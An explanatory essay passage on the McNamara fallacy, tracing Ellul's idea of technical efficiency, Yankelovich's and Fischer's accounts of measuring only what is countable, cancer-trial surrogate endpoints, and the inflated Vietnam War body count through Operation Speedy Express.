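# The McNamara fallacy: when what can be counted takes the place of a chosen end

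## Whether a method can be the most efficient before anyone chooses an end

The McNamara fallacy is the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, the United States Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, whose department followed the Vietnam War largely through numbers, most famously the count of enemy dead. Writers on management, medicine and schooling have since used the name for similar cases, in which people wanted something hard to count, picked a number to stand for it, and ended up pursuing the number instead.

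Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian and sociologist, held that modern societies do not really choose their methods, because people adopt the most efficient one regardless of what anyone wants. His critics answer that no method can be called the most efficient until someone has said what it is for. If they are right, someone has always made a choice that Ellul overlooked. The McNamara fallacy bears on this older dispute in the philosophy of technology because it seems to be a way for an aim to arise without anyone choosing it.

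### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux from 1944 until 1980. He set out his view in *La Technique* (1954), which appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The English title is a little misleading, as Matlack points out in *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014), because the book's subject is much wider than technology. By "technique" Ellul means all the methods, whatever people use them for, that somebody has worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". (He adds that the efficiency is absolute for a given stage of development, so a later method can always displace the present one.)

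Under this definition, a lathe counts as technique, and so does a filing system or a training schedule for runners. Matlack's examples are quantitative finance and standardised testing in American schools. In each case, somebody has taken something that people used to do by custom or feel, made its steps explicit, and calculated how to get more from it.

When a conference in Santa Barbara discussed a long essay by Ellul in 1962, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that the definition took in too much. Its breadth does make Ellul's case harder to prove, because his claims about efficiency have to hold for schools and prisons as well as for rolling steel. Anyone can weigh the steel that a rolling method produces, but the people who run a school or a prison may not agree on what its product is.

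### The passage on automatism

Ellul ascribes seven characteristics to modern technique. One is automatism, his name for the process by which people adopt the most efficient method without anyone really choosing it. His argument for it in *The Technological Society* (pp. 79–85) starts from the "one best way", a slogan that American time-and-motion engineers such as Frank Gilbreth had made famous early in the twentieth century. Ellul argues that once people have measured and calculated everything, and one method is plainly more efficient than its rivals, they move to that method without anyone directing the change.

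Ellul then compares this with arithmetic. Nobody chooses between 3 and 4, because 4 is greater whatever anyone feels about it. He says there is likewise no choice between two technical methods, because the results of one are "calculated, measured, obvious, and indisputable" and settle the matter. The person who seems to be choosing only records what each method achieves and picks the more efficient one, which Ellul says a machine could also do. In his view, an operation that surgeons once could not perform but now can is no longer a matter of choice either.

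Taken literally, this picture is strange, since methods do nothing themselves and people adopt them. Ellul came close to a more careful version in a later book, *The Technological System*, where he writes that technology develops "as if" the system were growing by an inner force, without decisive human intervention. People act at every step, but they work on the same problems with the same equipment, so it matters little which people they are, and the same discovery turns up in several countries within months. Applied to the choice of methods, the claim is that anyone who saw the figures would pick the same method.

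So the results in the passage are indisputable because someone has calculated and measured them. Where nobody has done so, two people can keep disagreeing about which method is better, and the comparison with 3 and 4 doesn't apply.

Ellul's argument also contains a condition. After discussing the contest between two technical methods, he turns to the contest between a technical method and a traditional or improvised one, and writes that "if a desired result is stipulated" no choice between them remains. Someone may keep the traditional method out of loyalty or a love of freedom, but will lose to those who did not. The condition is easy to miss because Ellul does not ask who stipulates the result. It must also apply to the contest between two technical methods, because nobody can judge one method's results greater than another's until it is settled which results count.

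In a 1983 essay, excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), Ellul distinguishes ideal ends, such as justice or freedom, from goals, such as those of a nation, and from immediate objectives, such as the particular problem a researcher is working on. He holds that science and technique develop according to objectives, rarely in relation to goals, and never for the sake of ideals. On this reading, people comparing methods nearly always have a stipulated result to compare them by. A plant breeder whose job is to raise the yield of wheat can compare two strains without a theory of the good life.

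That is a fair description of how technical work goes, and it makes the condition look harmless. But it doesn't explain why the breeder's job is to raise yield rather than improve flavour or shorten the farmer's working hours. In the same essay, Ellul asks who is supposed to impose ends on the whole apparatus and replies that no one knows. He may be right that no single person or body could, but someone still decided that the breeder should work on yield.

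### The ends-relativity objection

The objection, which can be called the ends-relativity objection, is that "most efficient" has no definite meaning until someone has said which results count and which sacrifices matter. Efficiency is a ratio of something wanted to something given up. If people change what they want, or what they mind giving up, the ratio changes even though the method stays the same.

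Even physical efficiency, which sounds objective, depends on which output someone wants. Energy is conserved, so every device would be 100 percent efficient if all of its output counted. An incandescent bulb turns a few percent of its electricity into visible light and nearly all the rest into heat. It is wasteful as a lamp, but it wastes almost nothing when a farmer hangs it over a box of chicks to keep them warm.

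With more than one kind of cost, the trouble gets worse. Suppose that two methods of growing grain on the same field give these (invented) figures for one season:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Labour | 50 worker-days | 20 worker-days |
| Fuel | 20 units | 40 units |
| Grain per worker-day | 2 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Grain per unit of fuel | 5 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

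Method A uses fuel two and a half times as efficiently as method B, and B uses labour twice as efficiently as A. Both comparisons are measured and indisputable, but they don't determine which method to use.

Fixing the desired result does not make the methods easier to rank. If the farm needs exactly 80 tonnes and A can be scaled down in proportion, A takes 40 worker-days and 16 units of fuel, while B takes 20 worker-days and 40 units of fuel. Ellul's condition covers only the desired result, and it would have to cover labour and fuel too.

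The usual solution is to price the labour and the fuel. Let a worker-day cost *w* and a unit of fuel cost *f*. A tonne of grain then costs 0.5*w* + 0.2*f* by method A and 0.25*w* + 0.5*f* by method B, so A is cheaper when *w* is less than 1.2*f*, and B when it is more. Once the prices are set, each method has a single cost per tonne, and the comparison really is like the one between 3 and 4.

A farmer who simply minimises costs has decided to count what he pays for and to leave out what he does not, such as smoke or worn-out soil. He may feel, with some justice, that he has chosen nothing, and a defender of Ellul could point out that no single person sets market prices. Ellul himself could hardly use this defence, because he remarks, in discussing the technologies that planners recommend to poor countries, that economic efficiency has long ceased to be the gauge of technological efficiency.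 He does not name a common unit that could replace money in the calculation.

Some methods can be compared without prices. Suppose a method C yields 100 tonnes for 45 worker-days and 18 units of fuel. C uses less labour and fuel than A and produces as much grain, so anyone who cares about those three quantities, however they weigh them, will drop A. Automatism is most plausible here, and no doubt many real improvements are of this kind, such as a new pump that moves more water, burns less coal and breaks down less often. But C is no better than B on labour, and the comparison covers only the listed quantities, which don't include what any of the methods does to the land.

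Suppose the comparison also includes the land, and that A exhausts the soil after 10 seasons while B leaves it fertile for 40. A still gives more grain in any one season, 100 tonnes against 80, but over the life of the field it gives 1,000 tonnes against B's 3,200. A family that wants the field to bear a crop in thirty years' time can get that from B but not from A, so for that family A's efficiency is zero, however little fuel it burns. The measurements in the first table were all correct, but this family wants something they did not cover.

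### "From some point of view"

Ellul saw at least part of this. He grants that people still seem to be choosing when they abandon a method that had proved excellent "from some point of view". But he answers that they have only analysed the results more thoroughly and found the method less efficient from another point of view. His examples are industry, which first concentrated production in enormous plants and then began to break them up, and firms that give up a system with very high output for one whose output per head is lower but steadier. He says that in all such cases people are just improving the method.

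Whether that concedes the objection depends on why people move from one point of view to another. If managers built a giant plant to maximize output and later found that transport and breakdowns were offsetting the gain, their aim stayed the same and their calculations improved. Ellul's argument can account for that case. But a manager who accepts fewer goods per worker in return for fewer bad months has traded one good for another, and studying the output figures more closely could not have told him how many goods that steadiness is worth. A cautious owner and a bold one could read the same report and choose differently. So Ellul has conceded that efficiency varies with the point of view, but he has not shown that calculation moves people from one point of view to another, which automatism also requires.

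Another of his examples has the same weakness. Ellul reports the storm of protest that met a trade unionist who called productivity a social scourge in times of recession, and takes it as a sign that nobody may question the technical axiom. That is a shrewd remark about public opinion, but the protesters did not prove the unionist wrong with a calculation. He was counting jobs while his opponents were counting goods, and if jobs are the desired result, the machine that replaces ten workers is the less efficient method.

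The ends-relativity objection therefore defeats the claim that the better method is indisputable in the way that 4 is greater than 3. It does not refute Ellul's observation that people often behave as if it were, and that behaviour needs an explanation. The view of efficiency held by Herbert Simon, the American economist and theorist of organisations, does not provide one. Simon regarded efficiency as neutral because he thought people decide what benefits they want, and the efficient method is the one that provides them with the fewest resources. This turns the objection into a reassurance by assuming that people choose their ends first.

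Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, thinks that people often judge efficiency without first choosing an end. In *A Note on that Dirty Word "Efficiency"* (1982), he argues that efficiency "inevitably means measurable efficiency". His more informal *What could possibly be wrong with "efficiency"?* (2014) gives two examples. When told that a restaurant is efficient, most people think of quick service and few think of good food. When told that a house is efficient, they think of its energy bills, though hardly anyone buys a house for those. Mintzberg gives no survey figures for this observation, but readers can test it on themselves. He adds that costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so drives for efficiency tend to become cost-cutting that reduces unmeasured benefits.

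Some losses also go uncounted. Waste comes in many forms, as Ketokivi notes in *Do You Have an Efficient Organization?*. A delayed flight or an expired vaccine is easy to see, but an organisation can also waste its members' attention, which no one enters in the accounts. In the farming example, the crop can be weighed at the end of the harvest, but the state of the soil may take ten years to show.

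This suggests a possible way to defend automatism against the ends-relativity objection. Where nobody has put an aim into a form people can act on, whatever is easiest to measure becomes the aim by default, and people then rank methods by it. There would be a desired result, as Ellul's condition requires, though no one would have chosen it.

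## What the McNamara fallacy is, and what it is not

Daniel Yankelovich (1924–2017), an American social scientist who ran a market and opinion research firm, named the McNamara fallacy on 15 October 1971 in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York. The magazine *Sales Management* published an article by him on the theme that November. Later writers, such as Stavrow in *The McNamara Fallacy*, usually cite a 1972 text, *Corporate Priorities*, rather than the speech.

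Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces his definition from the magazine. In it, someone facing a complex problem "full of intangibles" decides to measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the others are difficult to measure or because he assumes they aren't very important or don't exist.

Yankelovich said that business and government had justly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's method, and that the trouble came from applying it "too literally". According to Jono's newsletter post *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich also called McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man". His example of the trouble came from the Ford Motor Company, where McNamara had been president before he went to the Pentagon. Yankelovich had given Ford research on small cars that included both statistics and findings about what the cars meant to their buyers. The company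 kept the demographic figures, which he thought less significant, and discarded the findings about meaning.

The fallacy's name came from Yankelovich's work with Ford and not from McNamara's conduct of the Vietnam War, according to a Sketchplanations contributor who went back to the magazine article and commented under Jono's post. Some accounts say Yankelovich blamed the fallacy for the American defeat in Vietnam, but he can't have been explaining a defeat in October 1971, because American troops were still fighting there and Saigon did not fall until 1975. An audience in 1971 would surely have thought of the war on hearing McNamara's name, but other writers made the war the standard illustration.

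### The four steps

Yankelovich describes the fallacy in four steps. People measure what is easy to measure, leave out the rest or give it an arbitrary value, presume the rest is unimportant, and finally say it does not exist. An invented case helps show what goes wrong at each step. A town has two library branches and can afford to keep one. The council wants children to grow up as readers. The old branch lends 30,000 books a year and holds a reading hour that 500 children attend. The new branch lends 36,000 books a year and has no reading hour.

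The council begins by counting loans. This is easy and accurate, because staff scan every book, and Yankelovich says of this step that it is "ok as far as it goes". Nobody believes anything false yet. The only risk is that the council will pay less attention to the children, because it will see the loan figure at every meeting but will not see them. Yankelovich returned to this point in a 2000 interview, recalling the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's saying that what counts in American politics is what is measured. Economists measured productivity and unemployment, so the country concentrated on those. Moynihan complained that society lacked comparable indicators for other things, so he wanted more measurement.

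Next the council either leaves the reading hour out of the comparison or gives it an arbitrary number, a step Yankelovich calls "artificial and misleading". Suppose an official decides that each child at the reading hour is worth *k* loans. The old branch then scores 30,000 + 500*k* against the new branch's 36,000, and the two are level when *k* is 12. If the official sets *k* to 5, the new branch comes out ahead by 36,000 to 32,500, but if he sets it to 20, the old branch does, by 40,000 to 36,000. Nothing observed in either library determines *k*, so the official has in effect picked the winner. Leaving the reading hour out is the same as setting *k* to zero, which is just as arbitrary but harder to notice because nobody has to write it down.

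What the council has left out may also be hard, but not impossible, to measure. The council could follow the children for ten years and find out how much they read, but that would be expensive and slow, and it has to decide by spring.

Eventually the council members presume that the reading hour doesn't matter much, which Yankelovich calls blindness. This is a mistake in reasoning as well as a false belief, because how easily something can be measured depends on the available instruments and budget, while its importance depends on what the town wants and what would bring that about. The council has learned only that it has no figure for the reading hour.

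The last step is to say that what can't easily be measured doesn't exist, which Yankelovich calls suicide. Few people believe this literally, since few would deny that children enjoy stories. More often, someone says there is no evidence that the reading hour has any effect, which is true because nobody has looked. Then someone repeats this as a claim that the reading hour has no effect, and the council comes to believe something false.

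### Fischer's version

The American historian David Hackett Fischer had described much the same error a year before the speech. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), he defines the "quantitative fallacy" as the idea that "the facts which count best count most". He also quotes a slogan, which he attributes to enthusiasts for counting, that a thing nobody can measure "does not exist significantly". The word "significantly" leaves the slogan somewhere between calling such a thing unimportant and denying that it exists.

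One of his examples is Jackson Turner Main's 1965 book on social class in revolutionary America. Main largely confined himself to what he could count, such as income, property and occupations, and concluded that class rested on property more than on inherited status. Fischer objects that this method favoured property, because inherited status involves matters such as deference, which are much harder to count. Another example is Richard Merritt's 1966 study of seven colonial newspapers, which traced the growth of an American community by counting how often they printed American and British names and symbols. Merritt did not sufficiently consider whether the references were friendly, and Fischer remarks that by the same standard Hitler's speeches would show a sense of community with the Jews.

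The criticism of Merritt is stronger than the criticism of Main. A count of names can't distinguish affection from hatred. But Fischer infers Main's "tacit assumption" from the material Main chose, and a historian who had good independent reasons to think that property mattered more might have written a similar book. To show that someone has committed the fallacy, one has to show that he counted some things and left out others because the others were hard to count.

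Fischer thought that historians should count everything they can, using the best statistical method available. He also named the opposite error, the "antinomian fallacy", which is the belief that the facts that are easiest to count matter least. His examples include the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who wrote that almost all important questions are important precisely because they have no quantitative answers. That would still make ease of counting a guide to importance, only in reverse. Fischer held that the problem, not the tools, should determine what is significant.

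Fischer and Yankelovich were concerned with different kinds of damage. The error Fischer described left historians with a mistaken account of what had happened. When people have to act, as a manager or a town council does, the error can change what they are trying to do.

### Where the aim changes

In the library case, the council's aim changes when it leaves the reading hour out of the comparison and keeps whichever branch lends more, not when it starts counting loans. From then on, it acts as if it wanted loans, whatever it says it wants. This can happen even if every member thinks the hour is valuable and regrets that there was no way to include it.

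Leaving something out doesn't always have this effect. If both branches held the same reading hour, omitting it wouldn't change the choice, and if each child at the hour were worth only 3 loans, the council would have kept the new branch anyway. The council acts on a different aim from the one it professes only when the branches differ enough in what it didn't count to reverse their ranking.

The false beliefs matter because they make the mistake harder to correct. Suppose that, after the old branch has closed, a researcher shows that the children who went to its reading hour read twice as much at sixteen as other children. A councillor who had merely left the hour out of the sum would see that she had closed the wrong branch. But a councillor who had come to think that a library exists to lend as many books as possible would find the research interesting and see no mistake. What she wants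 has changed, and not only what she acts on. (Accounting researchers study a related confusion under the name of surrogation, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a similar change in people's values value capture.)

People don't have to take the steps in order either. Yankelovich's definition allows for someone who measures only the easy parts because he already assumes the others are unimportant. His belief then causes the omission, and better measuring tools would not help because he wouldn't think to use them.

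### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the streetlight effect

Writers often mention the McNamara fallacy together with three other ideas about measurement. Most real cases involve more than one of these ideas, so they are easiest to tell apart in examples simplified to involve only one.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. Suppose that for many years prices have risen faster whenever the total in people's current accounts grew faster, so the central bank tries to control prices by restraining that total. Banks and their customers then move money into savings accounts, from which they can spend it nearly as easily, and prices go on rising while the total stays on target. Nobody's job depends on the figure, and nobody falsifies it.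 The central bank cares about prices throughout, and it can see from the price index that its policy has failed.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns how people behave when a measure is used to judge them. Jono explains that when important decisions depend on a metric, people are under more pressure to cheat, and the metric does more damage to the activity it was meant to monitor. Jono's example is a police force that under-reports or downgrades crimes because jobs depend on the crime rate. That case also fits Goodhart's law, since the crime rate stops showing how much crime there is. Campbell's law can apply without Goodhart's. If a force promotes officers according to the share of burglaries they solve, officers may begin to avoid long fraud inquiries, even if everyone records burglaries honestly. The figure is still a good measure of how well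 the force handles burglary, but the promotions have distorted police work. If the chief knows this and worries about fraud, he has not committed the McNamara fallacy.

The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where it is easiest to look. Fischer takes the story behind it from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan: a drunkard looks for his house key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it some distance away. Fischer uses the story to illustrate the quantitative fallacy, which is closely related. But the drunkard still wants his key, and he will know when he gets home that he doesn't have it. He would be committing the McNamara fallacy if he found a coin under the lamp and was satisfied with that instead.

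Jono's example of the McNamara fallacy is the weight of bicycles. Weight is easy to measure accurately and compare across models, so it often gets more attention than handling, reliability or ease of repair. A rider who chooses the lightest model for its weight may well end up with a bicycle he dislikes. This is not a case of Goodhart's law, because the weight on the label is correct and was never a good guide to handling. Nor is it a case of Campbell's law, because nobody has cheated or come under pressure to cheat.

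A Goodhart failure needs a measure that once tracked its object, while the McNamara fallacy can occur with an accurate count that nobody has tampered with, so the remedies differ. When a measure has stopped tracking its object, people can audit it, replace it or stop attaching rewards to it. In the bicycle example, auditing the weights would only make the rider more confident in the number. The body count in Vietnam seems to have failed in both ways, since many officers believed that the figures were inflated, and even accurate figures would have left out the enemy's resolve.

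### A firm that wants only profit

Whether someone commits the McNamara fallacy depends on their aim, just as efficiency does. Suppose a firm wants only profit, measures only profit, and ignores whether its staff are happy or its products beautiful. By the definition, it has committed no fallacy, because it has left out nothing it wants, except so far as happy staff or beautiful products affect profit. An outsider may think the owners ought to want something better, but that is a moral criticism of their ends.

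Real firms rarely avoid the fallacy so easily, because "profit" usually means profit over many years, while the accounts report it a year or a quarter at a time. Merchant and Bruns argue in *Measurements to Cure Management Myopia* that traditional accounting measures often encourage short-sighted actions. A manager who cancels a machine's maintenance raises this year's profit but loses more than he saved when the machine breaks down. They recommend judging top managers by shareholders' returns, and middle managers by a combination of economic returns and the cash flow they generate. A firm that wants long-run profit but pursues this year's figure because the long run is hard to measure does commit the fallacy, even though its aim and its measure are both called profit.

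The profit-seeking firm also makes the fallacy harder to diagnose. A second firm might have had founders who wanted to build good cars, but managers who counted sales, then stopped asking about quality, and eventually came to think that only profit was worth wanting. Today it may behave exactly like the firm that has only ever sought profit. Only its history shows that one aim has displaced another, and its present managers will not feel that anything is missing.

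### A clinic that treats blood pressure

A clinic can give patients drugs to lower their blood pressure without committing the McNamara fallacy. Most people with high blood pressure do not feel it, and they want to avoid strokes and heart attacks. The clinic aims for a lower blood pressure reading instead, which it can get with a cuff in a few minutes. It can justify relying on that number, apart from its convenience, because in large trials of several kinds of drug, the patients whose blood pressure fell also had fewer strokes.

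That reason applies only to the kinds of drug and patient in the trials, and a new drug that lowers blood pressure in some other way might not prevent as many strokes. It also applies only to strokes and heart attacks, while an elderly patient may also care about not being dizzy when she stands up. If the doctor increases her dose until the reading is right and dismisses the dizziness because the chart has no column for it, he commits the fallacy even though blood pressure is a valid proxy for her risk of stroke and heart attack.

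### Progression-free survival

Cancer trials are a harder case because experts disagree about whether the connection holds. The plainest result of such a trial is overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause. Progression-free survival is the time until the disease gets measurably worse or the patient dies, whichever happens first. Doctors usually judge worsening from scans that show tumours have grown by a set amount or new ones have appeared. Progression-free survival doesn't directly record how a patient feels or how long she lives after the disease worsens.

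Researchers have a good statistical reason to use progression-free survival. Suppose a drug doubles the typical time to progression from 4 months to 8, and patients in both groups then live for another 16 months. Typical survival is about 20 months without the drug and 24 with it. The drug roughly halves the rate of progression, a ratio of 0.5, but it reduces the rate of death only to about 20/24, or 0.83, of what it was. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of events researchers must observe is about 31.4 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the ratio. They would need about 65 progressions or deaths to detect the effect on progression, but about 940 deaths to detect the effect on survival. A trial of ordinary size would probably miss the 4-month gain in survival.

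Treatment after the trial can further obscure a drug's effect on survival. Many trials let patients in the comparison group receive the new drug once their disease progresses, so both groups may live equally long even if the drug works.

The measure became common for reasons like these. HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an 'imperfect science'* (2014) cites a count by the Canadian oncologist Christopher Booth and colleagues of randomised drug trials in breast, colorectal and the main type of lung cancer. In a period starting in 2005, 26 percent of these trials used progression-free survival as their primary endpoint, the result on which researchers agree in advance to judge a trial. Booth and Eisenhauer (2012) asked in the subtitle of *Progression-Free Survival* whether the measure was "Meaningful or Simply Measurable?" They pointed out that some trials had led to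 new approvals or changes in standard treatment by showing longer progression-free survival without a corresponding gain in overall survival. They took this as a sign that oncologists increasingly believed in delaying progression.

Friends of Cancer Research (2008), an American advocacy organisation, describes two such approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2005 the FDA approved sorafenib for advanced kidney cancer based on progression-free survival, with no statistically significant gain in overall survival. It later gave provisional approval to bevacizumab for breast cancer, after a trial in which adding the drug to chemotherapy nearly doubled the median time without progression but did not significantly lengthen life. Neither result proves that the drug failed to extend lives, because a real gain can easily fall short of significance, as the invented trial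 shows. But further trials of bevacizumab found smaller delays in progression and still no survival gain, and the FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011.

Whether researchers commit the McNamara fallacy by using progression-free survival depends on how they handle what it leaves out. If they have evidence that a longer delay in progression goes with longer or better life in a particular cancer, they are like the blood pressure clinic. If the disease is slow, they may have no practical alternative. The Canadian oncologist Ian Tannock says that trials in pancreatic cancer, where median survival is about a year, should not use progression-free survival, but that an earlier endpoint is necessary where patients live for several years. People commit the fallacy when they conclude from the delay alone that patients are better off. *Biased Evaluation in Cancer Drug Trials* (Tannock, Pond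 and Booth, 2022) discusses how the measure can mislead people about both survival and quality of life.

A defender could answer that patients value the delay itself, because a stable scan is a relief and growing tumours often hurt. If so, the measure captures part of what they want, and the trial resembles the firm that measures the profit it seeks. But someone would have to ask the patients and weigh their answers against the side effects of the extra months on treatment. HemOnc Today quotes one person who similarly argues that what patients really want from therapy should determine the endpoints.

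Regulators have moved towards requiring more information about overall survival while still accepting progression-free survival, which is quicker to measure. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Reiterates Preference For Overall Survival Data For Lung Cancer Approvals*, the FDA had already told makers of lung cancer drugs that overall survival was the best test, but that progression-free survival might support approval if the effect was "substantial and statistically robust". In August 2025 the agency published draft guidance for all cancer drugs, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*. Pink Sheet's *Plan Ahead To Rule Out Harm When Survival Not The Endpoint* reports that a company that chooses another primary endpoint should commit in advance to analysing overall survival too, to check for harm. Targeted Oncology's *FDA Draft Guidance Could Change Designs of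 Future Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) adds that the agency wants overall survival as the primary endpoint particularly where the disease is quickly fatal or existing treatments prolong life.

The guidance doesn't bind companies, and the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed it as a draft in July 2026. It may not change much, since Harpreet Singh, a former director of one of the agency's oncology divisions, says in Targeted Oncology's *Defining Survival* (2025) that the guidance clarifies existing expectations without fundamentally changing them. The FDA also hasn't turned against early endpoints in general. In January 2026 it published a draft on using two early signs of response in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as grounds for accelerated approval.

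According to OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, Bishal Gyawali, an oncologist at Queen's University in Canada, responded to the guidance by asking whether the FDA wants survival as a safety endpoint or an efficacy endpoint. As a safety endpoint, survival shows whether a drug shortens lives, while efficacy requires the drug to lengthen them. A drug that delays progression by four months without changing survival would pass the safety check and fail the efficacy test. If survival is only a safety check, companies have to count deaths they might otherwise have left out of the analysis, but they can still design the drug and the trial to delay progression.

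## How the body count worked in Vietnam

Armies had counted enemy dead long before Vietnam, but they could usually measure progress by territory as well. After the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied commanders counted dead Germans, but they also tracked their advance by the towns they took and the hedgerows they crossed. A commander who doubted the count could check the front line. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts this with Vietnam, which had no comparable front line, to explain why American officers with experience of the Second World War found it so hard to tell whether they were winning.

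American forces in South Vietnam had no front line to advance. The United States was defending a government that already claimed the whole country. Its opponents were the Viet Cong, who were southern communist insurgents, and the regular army of North Vietnam. American troops could sweep a district, but the insurgents could return once the troops left. Washington never permitted a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or of Laos, through which the North sent men and supplies, so the army couldn't win by taking the enemy's territory either.

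The army settled on attrition, which means killing or disabling enemy soldiers faster than the enemy can replace them. Measuring the rate of attrition required counting bodies. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, gave General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces in Vietnam, a list of goals for the year. One was to wear down the enemy "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". Others were to raise the share of the population living in secure areas and to deny the Viet Cong more of their bases. According to Daddis, Westmoreland treated the goals as a sequence, with attrition first.

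### The crossover point

If the enemy starts a month with *S* soldiers, gains *R* replacements and loses *L*, he ends it with *S* + *R* − *L*. Officials called the moment when *L* overtook *R* the crossover point. They expected enemy forces to shrink from then on, until the enemy's leaders saw that they could not win and gave up.

According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson in April 1967 that the enemy had 285,000 men in South Vietnam. He said that American forces seemed to have reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too.

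Analysts could not observe replacements directly, so they had to estimate how many recruits the Viet Cong found in the villages and how many soldiers came down the trails from the North. The North's population gives a rough idea of the losses it could sustain. The historian George Herring, in *America's Longest War*, puts the number of North Vietnamese who reached draft age each year at about 200,000. The American total for communist soldiers killed in action from 1965 to 1972 was 851,000, or about 106,000 a year. If another 35 men died of wounds or were permanently disabled for every 100 killed, as American headquarters came to assume, the average loss was about 144,000 a year. Losses were heavier in 1968, and the North could not send every young man south. But even by the American count, the communists lost fewer men in an average year than came of age in the North, and they were also recruiting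 in the South.

A real crossover would also have worked slowly. If losses had exceeded replacements by 3,000 a month, a force of 285,000 would have taken nearly four years to fall by half. A small error in either estimate could eliminate the surplus of losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that headquarters reported losses of 15,000 a month and estimated replacements at 12,000. If true losses were a fifth lower than reported, the enemy force would not have been shrinking.

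### From the field to Washington

After a firefight, a platoon or company reported the number of enemy dead to its battalion. The number then went up through brigade and division to the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. Staff officers there added up the reports and sent the totals to Washington.

The people at the bottom of this chain often had no exact number to report. Two companies might count the same body, or a helicopter crew might count the men they thought they had hit. Someone who went to check in thick jungle could well step on a mine. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, quotes H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. Schwarzkopf said that callers on the radio would ask for his body count, he would say he didn't know,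 and they would tell him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

The staff in Saigon could not tell an invented count of 250 dead from a real one. They increased each count to allow for enemy soldiers who died of wounds after leaving the battlefield or were permanently disabled. The allowance was 28 for every 100 counted dead at first and 35 by 1967. At the later rate, an invented count of 250 became about 338 enemy soldiers lost. The allowance was reasonable in itself, but it also enlarged every false report.

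Officers had strong reasons to report high body counts. MACV pressed unit commanders for them, and a commander who didn't supply them damaged his chances of promotion. Douglas Kinnard, an army general who later became a political scientist, remembered overhearing a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered that brigade commanders weren't hard to find. Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), takes the story from an oral history of the war, so it is one man's recollection of a conversation decades earlier. But it agrees with a confidential report that the army's acting general counsel commissioned in 1970. Type Investigations (2008), which published the journalist Nick Turse's research in the army's files, quotes the report's warning that tying rest periods, leave and decorations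 to body counts made the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, "practically irresistible".

The same kind of pressure affected other counts. In 1964, American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging its coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols said they then went where fishing boats were crowded and quick to search, rather than where they were more likely to meet the Viet Cong. The number of searches was probably accurate, unlike many body counts, but the patrols were worse at intercepting weapons.

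### How civilians became enemy dead

Viet Cong fighters often wore the same clothes as farmers, so soldiers who counted a body also had to decide whether it was an enemy's. In areas the army declared free-fire zones, troops could shoot without the usual restrictions and generally recorded everyone they killed as an enemy. Elsewhere they used rules of thumb, such as that anybody who ran from a helicopter was Viet Cong. In his memoir *A Rumor of War*, the former marine officer Philip Caputo recalled another rule, that anyone who was dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong.

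Major William Taylor recalled flying over rice fields with a colonel who had the door gunner fire on two people below and reported them as dead Viet Cong. When Taylor asked how he knew, the colonel said they were wearing black pajamas. Taylor said he thought field workers wore those, and the colonel answered that they didn't in that area. Jeffrey Record, an adviser in the Mekong Delta, described helicopters firing on a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending it. He wrote that the official count included both the dead boys and the buffalo.

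In his 1970 end-of-tour report, Louis Janowski, another adviser in the delta, wrote that the share of Viet Cong among the people killed in one type of helicopter mission was about the same as their share of the population, which is what random shooting would produce. If 8 percent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 80 of every 1,000 people killed would be Viet Cong, but the crews could report 1,000 enemy dead. A unit that took great care and killed 1,000 armed fighters would report the same number.

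Janowski based his 8 percent on missions he had flown and casualties he had helped to evacuate, not on a systematic sample, so it is best read as an illustration. Still, anyone at headquarters could have checked a unit's body count against the number of weapons it captured. Fighters usually carry weapons and farmers usually don't, so a unit that was killing fighters should have captured a fair number of weapons.

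### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated rice-growing region south of Saigon. Its commander for most of that time was Major General Julian Ewell, who was notorious in the army for his emphasis on the body count. Turse gives the official result as 10,899 enemy dead, 748 captured weapons and 267 American dead, in line with the rounded figures in Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*. The division had captured about one weapon for every fifteen people it said it had killed.

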